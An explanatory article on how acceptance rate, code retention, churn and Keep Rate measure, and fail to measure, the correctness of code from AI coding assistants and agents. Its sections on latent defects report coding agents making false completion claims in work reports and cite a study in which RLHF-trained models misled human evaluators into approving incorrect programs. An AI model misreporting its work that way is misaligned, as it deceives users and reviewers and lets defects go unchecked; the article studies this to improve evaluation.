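# Acceptance rates, code retention and churn as measures of coding agents' output quality

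## What acceptance, retention and churn measure

Acceptance rate, retention and churn measure what people do with code that an AI system has written for them. Acceptance rate is the share of the system's suggestions that users accept. Retention refers to measures of how much of the code is still present after some time. Churn is the share of new lines that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards, often within two weeks. All three are passive metrics, meaning a company can calculate them from records its tools already keep, without anyone checking whether the code is correct.

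That makes them easy to collect, and companies that sell coding tools rely on them. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, a guide for businesses that buy its coding assistant Copilot, presents a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, compares versions of that agent by a retention measure. GitClear, which sells analysis of code histories, bases its warnings about AI and code quality partly on churn. How much these measures can show about correctness depends on what they count, which is easiest to see by following one piece of generated code over time.

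### From suggestion to later edits

Code completion, the older kind of assistance, shows programmers a language model's guess at the next words or lines as they type, based on the surrounding code. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, GitHub's study of people who used Copilot in early 2022, describes the process as a funnel that starts with an "opportunity", a point in the text where a completion might be appropriate. Some opportunities lead to a visible completion, users accept some of those, and some of the accepted ones are still in the file a little later. Acceptance rate is the share of shown completions that users accept, and it was 27% in that study. Persistence is the share of accepted completions that remain unchanged after 30, 120, 300 or 600 seconds. A looser version also counts completions whose edits come to less than about a third of the text.

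A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a programming task. Acceptance is hard to define for such agents. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent edits files directly, without first suggesting changes for the user to accept. GitHub's sample record for such edits shows 345 generation events, 2,342 added lines and zero acceptances. Dividing acceptances by generations would give a rate of 0%, even though the agent's code is already in the files.

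Anthropic reports an accept rate for its agent Claude Code, which is the percentage of the agent's proposed edits that users approve. Anthropic also totals the lines users have accepted, but warns in its documentation that this total "does not track subsequent deletions". Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells dashboards to engineering managers, points out that an engineer could accept 200 generated lines but produce a pull request of 10 lines.

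In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's retention measure, Keep Rate, as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The idea is that users who have to repair the output by hand or ask the agent to try again will keep less of it.

Up to this point the code may exist only on one person's machine. The later steps happen in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files. According to GitHub's glossary, the version-control program Git records who made each commit and when. Programmers then "push" their commits, which means uploading them to the team's shared copy of the repository. GitClear's churn measure starts from pushed code because the history now shows when each line was added and when somebody changed it.

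To get the commits into the project's main version, their author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers review and then merge or reject. Merge rate is the share of pull requests that they merge. To measure AI-written code after the merge, a company has to work out which merged lines came from the AI. For Claude Code, Anthropic compares the added lines with the output of sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. Code that developers have rewritten by more than 20% no longer counts as Claude Code's. A retention rate that started from the remaining lines would therefore leave out heavily repaired code and overstate how much of the agent's work developers keep.

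After the merge, researchers can follow each line through the project's history and measure its survival, the time it stays unmodified. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures this time from the merge of the line's pull request to the first later commit to the main version that changes or deletes the line. Many lines are still unmodified when a study ends, so their full survival time is unknown, and the analysis uses only the fact that they lasted at least until then.

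### The formulas and their denominators

| Metric | What goes on top | What it is divided by | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions or edits that users accept | Suggestions shown, or edits put to the user | No clock |
| Retained characters | Characters from accepted suggestions that are still present later | Nothing, if given as a total; suggestions, if given as an average | At acceptance |
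| Keep Rate | Proposed changes still in the codebase | All changes the agent proposed | At the proposal |
| Two-week churn | New lines that somebody reverts or substantially revises within 14 days | All new lines pushed | When the author writes and pushes the line |
| Survival at time *t* | Merged lines still unmodified at *t* | All merged lines | At the merge |
| Merge rate | Pull requests merged | Pull requests opened | No clock |

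The survival entry is exact only if every line is under observation until time *t*. Studies usually have lines of different ages, and then they use the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), multiplied over all times tᵢ up to t

nᵢ is the number of lines still unmodified and under observation just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number of those lines modified by commits at tᵢ. To compare agents with people, researchers estimate a hazard ratio, which is how likely agents' lines are to be modified at any given moment, relative to human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines are modified later than human lines.

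The choice of denominator (third column) can change a retention figure considerably. Keep Rate counts everything the agent proposed, so code that the user discards immediately lowers the rate. Persistence counts only accepted completions, and survival counts only merged lines, so both exclude rejected code. Two companies could therefore both report 85% retention even though their users keep very different shares of the code the agents propose.

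The units vary too. A three-character completion and a thirty-line one each add one to an acceptance count, which is partly why some measures use characters instead. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* announced 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for a new Copilot model, but it does not give the time interval or make clear whether the figure is a total or an average. Heule and Katz do not state the intervals for Keep Rate either, or whether a "change" is a line or a whole edit. Academic studies are more explicit but no more uniform. Those that Rahman and colleagues list follow agents' code for periods ranging from three days to about a year, and they count lines, files, commits or whole pull requests.

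### An example with 200 lines

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add an invoice export to its accounting program. The agent proposes 200 lines in ten edits of 20 lines each. The user rejects one edit, accepts the other 180 lines and pushes them. Over the next two weeks colleagues change 27 of those lines, so 153 stay as the agent wrote them.

- Acceptance: 180 / 200 = 90%
- Retention of proposed lines: 153 / 200 = 76.5%
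- Retention of accepted lines: 153 / 180 = 85%
- Churn: 27 / 180 = 15%

The two retention figures differ only in their denominators. Churn and the retention of accepted lines add up to 100% over the same two weeks, so a company that reports both has not independently checked either one.

Small differences in procedure move the other numbers. If the 20 rejected lines had been one edit out of four, acceptance counted by edits would be 75%. If colleagues had made 9 of the 27 changes during review, replacing each line with another, a survival study would begin with the 180 merged lines and find only 18 of them modified, or 10%. (Real figures are of this order. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, between 8% and 12% of lines changed within 14 days of the merge, for human and AI authors alike.)

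Of the 27 lines, 20 changed because the accountants decided they wanted a different file format, although the agent had followed the original request. The other seven changed for a mixture of reasons, perhaps including a clumsy name and a real mistake. One of the 153 untouched lines contains a wrong condition, so the export leaves out every invoice dated on the last day of a month. The error is still unnoticed because nobody has compared an export with the books.

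In all of the retention and churn figures, the 20 harmless lines count against the agent and the faulty condition counts in its favour. Even if someone corrected that one line within the two weeks, churn would rise only from 15% to 15.6%. Renaming a variable that appears on two other lines would raise it more, to 16.1%.

### Churn as a defect predictor before AI assistants

Although such examples are easy to construct, reading churn as a sign of quality has a basis in research. In 1998 Munson and Elbaum reported that, in an embedded system of 300,000 lines, churn was among the measures most closely correlated with problem reports. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, a larger study by Nagappan and Ball at Microsoft in 2005, compared, binary by binary, Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The product had 2,465 binaries, or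 compiled program files, built from 96,189 source files and 44.97 million lines of code.

For each binary, the study used the number of defects recorded for the service pack and eight ratios calculated from the version history. Several ratios describe how much of the binary changed: added and changed lines divided by total lines, deleted lines divided by total lines, and changed files divided by all files. Others describe how the changes were made, such as the number of changes per changed file or the weeks of editing per file.

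A regression on the eight ratios accounted for 81% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while a regression on raw quantities, such as the number of changed lines, accounted for about 5%. The title uses the word "relative" because 500 changed lines are a much larger share of a 1,000-line binary than of a 100,000-line one. The ratio of added and changed lines to total lines alone had a rank correlation of 0.88 with defect density. When Nagappan and Ball fitted the model to 1,645 randomly chosen binaries and used it on the remaining 820, predicted and actual defect densities correlated at 0.89. The ratios also correctly classified about 89% of binaries as fault-prone or not fault-prone.

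This is strong evidence that, in one very large product, the binaries that changed most for their size also had the most recorded defects for their size. That can help a manager decide where to assign testers. It does not identify the faulty lines inside a binary, and it does not show that rewriting caused the faults or that each rewrite repaired one. The paper notes that "All churn is not due to bug fixes", and one of its eight ratios, added and changed lines divided by deleted lines, is meant to identify new feature development. The defects counted were only those that somebody had found and recorded, so an unnoticed fault in a binary that changed little would have made that binary look better than it was.

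The definitions of churn also differ. Nagappan and Ball count newly added lines as churn. If the accounting component in the example has 1,800 lines after the export is added, the agent's 180 new lines give it a relative churn of 10% before any colleague has changed them. Two-week churn measures only how much of the new code people soon rewrite. The Microsoft result is about parts of a system that change a lot, and it does not by itself establish that a low rate of early rewriting indicates good code.

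The industry's use of churn went beyond that evidence. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), GitClear's first large report on AI assistants, describes churned lines as changes that were "incomplete or erroneous" when their author pushed them. By that description, the 20 lines that changed with the file format would be mistakes. Harding (2026) writes more carefully in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* that churn has many causes and is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code". The report lists the relation between churn and defect rates as a topic for future research, two years after GitClear began warning about churn. Its main churn figure is a count of lines per developer per week, which resembles the raw quantities that performed poorly at Microsoft, although Harding compares it with the growth in developers' output.

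Rahman and colleagues call retention and churn established proxies for quality, based on earlier research on defects. But in their own survival analysis they treat a modification as neutral, because people also modify code to add features or adapt it to a new environment. They look separately for corrective maintenance, which is later changes that fix faults.

### Latent defects and false completion claims

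The faulty condition in the invoice export is a latent defect, meaning a fault in kept code that nobody has noticed yet. A fault, in the ordinary engineering sense, is an accidental condition that makes software fail to do what it should. The export can run every day without an error message and still be faulty if it leaves out some invoices, because its job is to include them all.

Coding agents add a second difficulty that hardly arises with code completion. When an agent finishes, it usually writes a work report, an account of what it did and achieved. Suppose the agent reports that it tested the invoice export on a full month of data and that all the invoices came through, but the session log contains no such test. This is a false completion claim, a statement that a task is done or works when the records do not support it. The claim could turn out to be true by luck, and an agent can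 leave a latent defect even when its report is honest. But false completion claims and latent defects can easily occur together, because a user who believes the test took place has less reason to run one.

None of the formulas in the table includes the work report or a test result. Acceptance, retention, churn and merge rate all record decisions that people made about code based on what they knew at the time, some of which came from the agent. Why can these metrics look good while agents falsely report finished work and latent defects accumulate? How closely do the metrics track correctness in practice?

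## Why a defect must be noticed before retention falls

A defect lowers retention only after somebody notices it and changes the code. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter.

### A model with three quantities

Take a batch of changes that an agent has made, and look after a fixed window, such as two weeks, at which of them are still there unedited. The model needs three shares:

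- q is the share of changes that are defective.
- d is the share of those defects that somebody notices within the window.
- u is the share of changes that people edit for unrelated reasons, such as wanting a different file format.

Assume that people always edit a change once they notice a defect in it, and that unrelated edits hit sound and defective changes equally often. A change then stays if it escapes unrelated edits (probability 1 − u) and has no noticed defect (probability 1 − qd):

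retention = (1 − u)(1 − qd)

Unrelated edits thin out sound and defective changes in the same proportion, so u drops out of the other figure of interest:

defective share of kept code = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The table works this out for three imaginary agents, with u at 10% for all of them.

| | Defective changes (q) | Defects noticed (d) | Retention | Defective share of kept code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
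| Agent A | 20% | 50% | 81.0% | 11.1% |
| Agent B | 20% | 10% | 88.2% | 18.4% |
| Agent C | 30% | 10% | 87.3% | 27.8% |

Agent C makes more defective changes than Agent A, and the share of defects in its kept code is two and a half times as high, yet its retention is 6.3 points higher. Agents A and B write equally good code, and B's retention is 7.2 points higher only because its users overlook more defects. Agent A would have to cut its share of defective changes from 20% to 4% to raise its retention by the same amount, if its users still noticed half of the defects.

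Suppose a company measures 88.2% retention and somehow knows that u is exactly 10%. It can divide 88.2 by 90 and conclude that qd is 2%, but it can't determine q and d separately. Perhaps 2% of the changes were defective and users caught every one, so the kept code has no defects. Perhaps 20% were defective and users caught a tenth of them, as with Agent B. Or perhaps 40% were defective and users caught a twentieth, in which case 38.8% of the kept code would be faulty. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

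Counting bug fixes separately removes most of the uncertainty about u, but leaves the uncertainty about d. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agents' and human code in 182 open-source repositories. People and agents modified both at similar overall rates. Within 180 days of the merge, however, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. In the model's terms these are two values of qd. Agents' code may have had about one and a half times as many defects, or somebody may have been looking at it harder. (Xia and Miller also ran automated scanners over both, which avoids the problem for the weaknesses that scanners recognise.)

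Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out in *Will It Survive?* that code may stay unmodified because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet, so high retention alone doesn't show that agents' code is good. They reasoned that if defects in agents' code merely surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. They saw no clear sign of this in at least five months of follow-up. This is some evidence in the agents' favour, although bug fixes also reflect only the defects that somebody found.

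### How a false completion claim can raise the score

A false completion claim, like the one about the invoice export, makes users less likely to check the work. This lowers d, the share of defects that users notice, but doesn't change q, the share of changes that are defective. When q is 20%, each 10-point drop in d raises retention by 1.8 points.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe how the effect can outlast the first user. A false claim that gets through review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing what the agent did. They did not measure how far such claims lower d. False claims could also raise d for a while, if a user who catches one starts to check everything.

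Such claims can mislead AI reviewers too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that review code, reports that every model endorsed a faulty condition in a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the code's intended behaviour, and the models took this as evidence that the code behaved that way.

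### Other reasons code stays, and harmless reasons it changes

Some code stays because nobody runs it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI-generated code, found unused parameters and unused structures more often in the AI-generated code. A fault in an unused structure can remain indefinitely. The comparison also found more unchecked return values in the AI-generated code, which let a program carry on after an operation has failed. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes quiet failure as a general tendency of such code, which may, for example, catch an error and continue as if nothing had happened. This claim is based on what engineers notice in their work, which is weaker evidence than a count. If it is right, d is lower for AI-generated code than for human code.

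Other code runs every day but hardly ever under the conditions that expose its fault. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) examines 125,183 Linux kernel bugs whose fixes named the commit that introduced them. Half lasted longer than 0.7 years, and the mean was 2.1 years. One networking bug lasted 19 years because exposing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test script in a loop, and nobody had done that. Most of this code predates coding agents, so slow discovery is not specific to AI-written code. The kernel may be unusual, and only about 28% of its fixes name the commit that introduced the bug. But security bugs elsewhere have also lasted a long time. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites an earlier study that found a median of 438 days. A two-week window is very short compared with these lifetimes, and the figures exclude bugs that nobody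 has found yet.

Developers may also leave code alone for fear of breaking something that depends on it. In a dormant project, retention is 100% whatever the quality of the code. Xia and Miller excluded dormant projects by keeping only those with at least 10 commits a month over the preceding six months.

Noticing a defect is necessary for retention to fall, but it isn't always enough. Contrary to the model's assumption, people sometimes keep code that they know is flawed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed what practitioners write about "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept the AI's code with little review. Many practitioners accepted the flaws in return for speed and kept the code as long as it worked.

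Conversely, most changes to code have nothing to do with defects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four commits that modify merged code fixes a defect, whether an agent or a human wrote the code. Of the changes to the content of lines, 18.8% affected only whitespace. Some recorded changes never happened. A program that tracked lines by their line number counted about twice as many modifications as one that tracked the lines themselves, because inserting a line at the top of a file shifts everything below it. When the researchers checked by hand, only 35.9% of the modifications recorded by the line-number method were real.

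The value of u also varies widely between projects. In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits modified 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. The samples are small, and one had just 30 lines, but this variation is the reason for the advice to compare an agent's figure only with one for human code from the same project, measured in the same way.

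### When retention ranks two agents correctly

Passive metrics are still useful because they are cheap to collect and cover every user and the tasks those users actually have. Heule and Katz argue that even the best benchmarks only approximate real usage, which is why Cursor also compares versions of its agent in A/B tests. Such a test randomly assigns users to one of two versions over the same period, so u should be about equal for both.

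If d is equal as well, the version with fewer defective changes always has the higher expected retention:

difference in retention = (1 − u) × d × (difference in q)

Retention still ranks two versions correctly when d differs moderately between them. If 20% of one version's changes are defective and 30% of the other's, the ranking is wrong only if users notice the better version's defects more than 1.5 times as often as the other's. The gap in retention may be small, as with Agents B and C, which differ by only 0.9 points. But a company would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with about 21,000 independent changes from each version, which a widely used product collects quickly.

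So the defence depends on whether d is about equal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured something close to d in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the checks supplied with the task did not catch. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

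The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. These results come from a laboratory session, and people might notice more over two weeks of ordinary use. But the differences are larger than the factor of 1.5 in the example.

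Random assignment deals with much of this, because both versions in an A/B test get a similar mix of beginners, experts and tasks. It can't remove differences that the versions themselves cause. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of one: participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an agent that visibly fails less often gets less scrutiny, and its silent defects last longer.

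*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives more direct evidence. The experiment compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, without knowing which version had written it. They could write and run their own tests. They approved the trained model's programs more often, although these were no more likely to be correct, and mistook more of its incorrect programs for correct ones. This corresponds to the step from Agent A to Agent B in the model above. The experiment used 2024 models and self-contained programming problems, so the effect may be quite different in size for current agents, but it shows that d can change from one version of a model to the next.

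An A/B test on retention is therefore most trustworthy for changes that are unlikely to affect how users check the code, such as a faster file search, and least trustworthy for a new model or a change in how the agent reports its work.

### What a random audit adds

A company can get around the identification problem by checking a random sample of kept changes for correctness. Suppose it checks 400 of Agent B's and finds 18.4% of them defective. The usual 95% margin of error is

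1.96 × √(0.184 × 0.816 / 400) ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8 points. The plausible range runs from 14.6% to 22.2%, which is enough to tell Agent B from Agent A with its 11.1%. A sample of 100 would have a margin of 7.6 points and could not separate them.

The audit and retention together also determine the other two unknowns. If u is 10%, retention gives qd = 2%, and the audit then gives q = 0.02 + 0.184 × 0.98, or about 20%. Users therefore noticed about a tenth of the defects.

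The sample has to be random, because if the company checked only changes that users had complained about, it would again be counting noticed defects. Researchers already check samples to answer other questions. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 of 2,092 merged pull requests to see whether agents had really written the code.

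An audit takes much more time than a passive metric. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect. At that pace, 400 checks would take 72 hours, and real changes are often larger than the single functions in those tasks.

Auditors also miss defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%. If auditors did no better, they would record Agent B's 18.4% as about 10%, close to Agent A's true figure. A company can estimate how much its auditors miss by mixing in changes with known faults and counting how many they find. Given the Selenium case, it would also be sensible for auditors to run the code before reading the agent's report.

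## Acceptance rates for code completion

Code completion tools show a few grey lines in the editor, and the user either presses a key to accept them or keeps typing, so there is hardly any time to notice a defect. Companies still adopted acceptance rate as a main measure of these tools, and a 2022 GitHub study did much to establish it.

A long code completion can be right in many ways, so a test outside the editor that compares it with the code somebody originally wrote will reject good alternatives. Scores from such offline tests could also drop in real use. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, mention a Microsoft tool whose top five suggestions included the right method 90% of the time in offline tests but only 70% in practice. Some makers of completion tools had therefore begun to count how often users accepted suggestions,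 assuming that more accepted code meant more benefit. Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, compared such counts with users' own reports of their productivity.

### GitHub's study of perceived productivity

Researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people in GitHub Copilot's free technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person's average rating was their score for perceived productivity. Over the four weeks, Copilot showed respondents an average of 1,872 completions each. They accepted an average of 504 (27%), and 241 of those were still unchanged ten minutes later.

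| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted completions / shown completions (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Accepted completions per hour of activity | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour of activity | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes / shown completions | 0.17 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds / accepted completions | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes / accepted completions | 0.00 |

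Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Persistence, the share of accepted completions that stay unchanged, had almost no correlation. Dividing the number of unchanged completions by the number shown instead gave a correlation of 0.17, but users who accept more completions will usually score higher on this measure too.

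The result surprised the researchers, who had expected persistence to be the better measure. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the user rewrites it. GitHub's *Research: How GitHub Copilot helps improve developer productivity*, a summary for the public, likewise reports that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. This is evidence against treating early edits as a sign of dissatisfaction, at least for short completions. It may not apply to agents, since people who hand over a whole task presumably hope to do less reworking themselves.

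Ziegler and colleagues did not check whether the accepted code was correct. One of the 12 statements was about quality, and it measured whether people thought their code was better with Copilot. The link to productivity is also based on people's impressions, and the researchers point to a small experiment in which Copilot users were enthusiastic but no faster.

The later version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, adds a breakdown by experience. Junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains, which could have produced the correlation by itself. But the correlation held within every experience group, ranging from 0.14 to 0.27. The study compared people who used the same model, so it doesn't establish that a new model with a higher acceptance rate is better, though companies went on to use the rate that way.

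GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) advertised a 6% relative increase in acceptance rate after the company changed both the model and the filtering of suggestions. GitHub also recommended acceptance rate to customers as a measure.

### Accenture and Zoominfo

GitHub tested Copilot in a large company together with the consultancy Accenture and economists at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They gave a random group of developers access to Copilot and withheld it from the others. According to GitHub's *Research: Quantifying GitHub Copilot's impact in the enterprise with Accenture* (2024), developers accepted around 30% of suggestions and kept 88% of the accepted characters in their editor. GitHub does not say how long after acceptance it measured the 88%, and the figure excludes the roughly 70% of suggestions that developers turned down.

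GitHub also reported 84% more successful builds and presented this as evidence of higher quality. A build turns source code into a program that can run, and companies often run automated tests at the same time. But the number of successful builds can rise simply because developers start more builds. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed what appears to be the same trial, with 320 developers in Southeast Asia between July and December 2023. The six researchers, two of whom worked at Microsoft, estimate that developers who took up Copilot ran 92% more builds, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

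Before the trial, about 51% of the control group's builds succeeded. For every 100 builds at that rate, the two estimates together imply about 192 builds, with successes rising by more than half, from 51 to 81, and failures more than doubling, from 49 to 111.

The extra failures don't necessarily mean that the finished code was worse. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted suggestions and then used the build to check them, which would produce many failed attempts before the program worked. In a trial with 1,746 developers at Microsoft, they found no significant change in build success, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. They call their estimates noisy and conclude only tentatively that the effect on quality may differ between companies. The Accenture result removes the main support for GitHub's claim that Copilot improved the code there, but it doesn't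 show that Copilot made the code worse.

In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) studied Copilot use at their employer, which sells data about businesses to sales teams and had about 400 active developers. They found short-term productivity hard to measure, so they used acceptance rate, which GitHub had recommended. Over 26 days in late 2024, developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines. Rates for individual languages ranged from about 14% to 32%, with the main programming languages near 30% and HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL lower.

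Satisfaction, measured as the share of satisfied developers minus the share of dissatisfied ones, was 72%. In the same survey, 77% of respondents thought the quality of their work had improved. Developers also complained that Copilot did not account for the company's own business logic and that its code varied in quality, so they had to spend time vetting it. Bakal and colleagues note that accepting part of a suggestion counts as accepting all of it. They were also monitoring software delivery measures, but put off reporting the results until they could tell which effects were due to Copilot. Like GitHub's survey, the study gives no count of defects in the accepted code.

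### What moves acceptance besides quality

Acceptance rates at Zoominfo differ by language, so a company's average depends on what its developers are working on. If a team gets half of its suggestions in a language with a 32% acceptance rate and half in one with a 14% rate, its overall rate is 23%. If a new project shifts the split to 80 and 20, the rate rises to 28.4% with the same model and the same people. The gap between languages could reflect quality, since Copilot may well be worse at SQL than at Java, but the rise in the team's rate reflects only the change in its mix of languages.

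Acceptance rates also vary with the time of day and week. Among American users in GitHub's study, acceptance averaged 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, although GitHub changed neither the model nor the prompts during those weeks. Ziegler and colleagues' regression pointed to habit, because users accepted fewer suggestions whenever they worked at times unusual for them. The researchers had first suspected that people were more relaxed outside work. Zoominfo also saw higher rates at weekends but could not explain them.

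Some developers accept more suggestions than others. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with many past acceptances, and to appear after longer pauses between suggestions. Using such features, a small neural network correctly predicted 92% of decisions on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. Its two most important features were the developer's past acceptance rate, which contains no information about the suggested code, and the version of the editor, which partly reflects the version of the model. Accepted suggestions came from older editor versions, so newer models either did worse by this measure or had more selective users.

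A vendor can change the rate more directly by changing the size of each suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. After the cut, they accept both halves of those 27, or 54 suggestions. They reject the first half of each of the other 73 and never see the second. The rate rises from 27% to 42.5% (54 of 127), but the files contain exactly the same code. Optimising for acceptance can have a similar effect unintentionally. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites earlier research in which it led to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

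A vendor can also show fewer suggestions without changing the suggestions themselves. The company in the study by Jiang and colleagues already had a filter that tried to predict rejections, and the researchers' network predicted them more accurately in tests. In 2025, GitHub published figures that show how much the number of suggestions can matter for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose a change to existing code near where the user is working. GitHub compared each new release with the previous one in an A/B test. The last column below multiplies the other two changes, assuming both are relative.

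| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Developers accepted more suggestions only after the April release, which had the smallest rise in acceptance rate. After the May release they accepted as many as before and had fewer to dismiss. This was an improvement, because developers had complained of too many suggestions and GitHub had made the model offer them less often in response. But it does not show that the May release gave developers 23% more useful code. GitHub says the quality of suggestions also improved, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

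### What vendors use now

Vendors began to qualify acceptance rate fairly early. Ansible Lightspeed, a completion service for a language that automates server set-up, counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user does not delete it afterwards. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the ordinary rate misleading because it includes suggestions that users later delete, and reports a "Strong Acceptance rate" of 49.1%. This is much higher than Copilot's 27% despite the stricter definition, which is a good reason not to compare products that serve different languages and users.

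In October 2025 GitHub acknowledged that it had originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. When it retrained its completion model, it also optimised for the number of characters that were accepted and retained. GitHub announced a 20% gain on that measure, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

Retraining could overcorrect the model. An early version wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments. A count of retained characters might not have revealed the problem, because a harmless comment can stay in a file for years.

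GitHub does check correctness before a release. It runs candidate models on repositories with good test coverage and measures how often the completed code builds and passes the tests. A separate language model grades the suggestions, and GitHub's own engineers try them out. An A/B test on users then decides whether the model ships, using acceptance, retained characters, speed and other measures. The improvements that GitHub put at the top of its announcement all come from usage and speed. (Cursor has gone further and trains Tab, its completion model, on users' acceptances.)

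GitHub's current dashboard guide for customers still interprets a rising acceptance rate as a sign of "increasing trust and usefulness". GitHub's list of definitions counts pressing the Copy button in chat as an acceptance, whatever the user then does with the code. Neither document tells managers to check whether a rise in the rate came from a new filter or a change of programming language.

The rates from 2022 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. The figures from GitHub's first study had already risen by the time the later version appeared, and they describe a tool that offered a few lines at a time. Completion was still Copilot's most widely used feature in October 2025, but agents do a growing share of the work, and GitHub leaves their edits out of its suggestion counts. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announces the general release of a dashboard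 that instead counts the lines that completions, chat and agents suggest, add or delete.

In July 2026 GitHub added an "impact dashboard", which sorts users by how they work with Copilot and shows how many pull requests each group merges and how quickly (GitHub, 2026). From these counts it calculates an "adoption multiplier". If engaged users merge 20 pull requests a month on average and passive users merge 10, the multiplier is 2. GitHub cautions that the two groups may differ in seniority or in the kind of projects they work on.

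The rule for sorting users into engaged and passive groups may also inflate the multiplier. GitHub counts a user as engaged after two active days in four weeks, and an automatic Copilot review of the user's pull request counts as activity. In a company that has turned on automatic reviews, developers could join the engaged group just by opening pull requests on two days, even if they wrote all the code themselves. Developers who opened no pull requests would have nothing to merge and would be more likely to stay in the passive group.

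## Keep rates for coding agents, and training on them

When an agent edits files directly, there is little for an acceptance rate to count, so Cursor looks at what happens after the edit. It runs A/B tests on real users and compares the versions on two measures of quality, the first of which is Keep Rate, its retention measure. For the second, Heule and Katz explain, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and pasting in a stack trace (the error listing that a crashed program prints) as a reliable sign that it failed.

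*Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, describes a test in which two groups of users had the same model, but only one group's agent could search the code by meaning as well as by matching text. With the extra tool, users retained 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Without it, dissatisfied replies rose by 2.2%. These results agreed with a separate test with known answers, in which the tool made agents 12.5% more accurate on average at answering questions about a codebase.

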